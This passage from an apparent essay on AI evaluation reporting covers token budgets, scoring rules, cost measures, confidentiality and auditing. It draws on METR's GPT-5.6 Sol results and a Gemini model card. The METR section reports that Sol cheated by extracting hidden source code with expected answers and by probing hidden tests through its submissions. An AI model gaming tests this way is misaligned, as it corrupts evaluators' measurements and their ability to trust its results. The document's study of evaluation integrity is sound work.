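All five figures come from the same answers. A developer could report any of the last four as a result "with 80 attempts", so the number of attempts means little without the rule for turning them into a score. Choosing the answer by the model's confidence scored lower than making a single attempt, even though the set of 80 contained more correct answers.

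The scoring rule can also change how much an effort setting seems to matter. In 80 attempts at each of 186 other problems, gpt-oss-20b found at least one correct answer for 91.9% of them at medium effort and 93.5% at high effort. When another model chose the final answer without seeing the solution, the scores were 75.8% and 81.7%. The gap rose from 1.6 to 5.9 points, but the results are too uncertain to rank the settings firmly. About 16% of the high-effort answers reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, so high effort might have done better with a higher limit.

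### Tokens, money or time

A report also has to choose a unit for compute, and the choice can favour one model over another. Suppose model A has 100 billion weights and generates 2 million tokens to solve a task. Model B has 20 billion weights and generates 6 million tokens, split equally among six copies running in parallel. B uses three times as many tokens but does about 60% as much arithmetic, because arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. If each copy generates tokens at the same speed as A, B also finishes in half the time.

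Token counts are easy to measure and don't change when a developer changes its prices. But models divide text into tokens differently, and outsiders usually don't know how many weights a commercial model has, so they can't estimate its computation from a token count.

The dollar cost of a run helps show whether a customer or an attacker could afford it, but it is a poor measure of the computing used because it also depends on hardware and pricing. For example, ARC Prize's estimate for the smaller o3 preview run fell from $200 to $26 per puzzle without anyone repeating the run.

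Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it doesn't show how much work ran in parallel. One copy working for ten hours and ten copies working for one hour may use the same compute. Elapsed time also depends on how busy the servers are.

Hariri and colleagues recommend using one unit to count everything done to produce the answer, including discarded attempts, checking answers, deciding when to stop, and choosing among candidates. These steps can add a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among 80 answers, for example, takes 3,160 comparisons. In one of their own graphs, though, they count only the answers generated and leave out the computation used by the model that chooses among them, which they acknowledge in the caption.

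Publishing several measures would serve most readers best. A developer could report the tokens read and written, the price on the test date, the elapsed time and the number of copies, all of which it already has. Readers could then use whichever suits their decision.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a complete list of settings may leave a result in doubt. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its submissions to learn about hidden tests.

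The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the test ruled out very little. The highest estimate was also far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

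METR published all three figures, which showed that the main uncertainty was about what counts as success. Publishing only 11.3 hours would have followed its normal method but hidden how much the result depended on one scoring rule. METR also warned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to preserve the exact text.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This judgment is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own results.

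### One system card, item by item

A reader can use the same standards to check a developer's own report. Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that Deep Think did not make the model better at hacking. The table shows how much of the set-up a reader could recover.

| Setting | Recoverable? | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Mode | Yes | Deep Think, compared with the ordinary mode |
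| Tokens per attempt | No | None |
| Cost per attempt | No | Google accounted for inference cost but gave no amount |
| Parallel attempts | No | None |
| Scoring | Partly | An earlier Google report explains that the tests estimate savings to an attacker |
| Effect of more compute | Partly | Google found no sign of greater capability at high compute, but did not quantify "high" |

Even the partial mark for scoring would be generous under STREAM. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) counts only information in the report itself, so that readers don't have to assemble the evidence from several documents.

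The missing numbers would fit in one sentence, and they could change how reassuring the finding is. If "high" meant $5,000 per task, the result would be good evidence that Deep Think gives little help to a well-funded attacker, but a $50 limit would leave most of that attacker's options untested.

METR's post on Sol does better by naming the harness, explaining the scoring and giving confidence intervals, but it also omits the token budget and effort level. Even careful evaluators can leave out run-time settings, which is a good argument for a short, fixed checklist that every report has to complete.

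### Reasons to publish less

The cost of testing is a serious objection to requiring every result to include a full capability curve of the kind Noam Brown recommends. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, at six effort levels in two harnesses, cost about $358,500. OpenAI could easily afford that, but many universities and small testing companies could not.

A curve over token budgets can be much cheaper. AISI's method needs only one set of long runs, which would cost about $3,550 per model on its hacking tasks. Effort levels need separate runs, so a tester with little money could test only the product's default and the highest level.

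Fewer attempts may also be enough when the aim is to rank models. In Hariri and colleagues' main mathematics experiment, rankings from eight answers per question had an average correlation of 0.992 with rankings from all 80, and rankings from one answer had an average correlation of 0.967. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other models and tests. Cost does not justify omitting the settings of a test that has already been run.

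Developers may also want to keep a harness secret because it gives them an advantage over competitors. This is a good reason to withhold the code but a weak one to withhold the token count, which reveals little about how the harness works. For sensitive details, STREAM lets a developer give the information to an independent organisation, which then confirms this in the published report.

That arrangement depends on the independent organisation being free to publish its findings. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could have legally blocked any that depended on private information. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing before the test that the evaluator may always publish the budget, the number of attempts and whether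 it considers the result reliable.

The riskiest details to publish are those criminals could use directly, such as a working hacking harness or prompts that get around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to redact dangerous material from examples. A token budget is much less useful to attackers, who can keep spending until an attack works. A detailed curve might still help them plan how much to spend, so for the most dangerous abilities a developer could publish a broad cost range and give the exact figures to a government tester.

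### Who could verify a reported setting

If a developer sells access to a setting, any customer can repeat the test. A hundred independent runs usually give a success rate within about 10 percentage points of the true rate. That many runs is enough to detect that a product solves 30% of tasks when its developer claims 60%, but far too few to detect a drop from 60% to 57%.

If outsiders can't buy access to the setting, verifying the result requires the developer's cooperation or an authority that can demand records, such as the European Commission. The International Network recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment. Evaluators should store these with the model version, the provider, the settings and an identifier for the exact version of the test code. If another model graded the answers, they should keep its logs too.

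The records must also cover runs that the developer didn't publish. The International Network advises evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or final, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. It also recommends choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. An auditor with these records could see whether a developer had picked the best of many final runs. The auditor could also compare the records with the developer's computing bills to check that no runs were missing.

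Reproducing text word for word is much harder than confirming a score. Hariri and colleagues would require the random numbers used for each answer, the software versions, the numerical precision and how the server grouped requests. For most claims, an auditor needs only a new set of runs whose score agrees with the original within a margin fixed in advance.

An outside tester also has to check that the provider is serving the model properly, since lower numerical precision or a software fault can weaken it. The International Network suggests comparing results on a small exploratory set with published scores, but that set may have only two to five questions. With five questions, a properly served model that normally gets 80% right will get three or fewer right about 26% of the time. A model weakened to 60% will do so about 66% of the time. Such a check can catch a completely broken model,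 but detecting a smaller loss takes a much larger sample.
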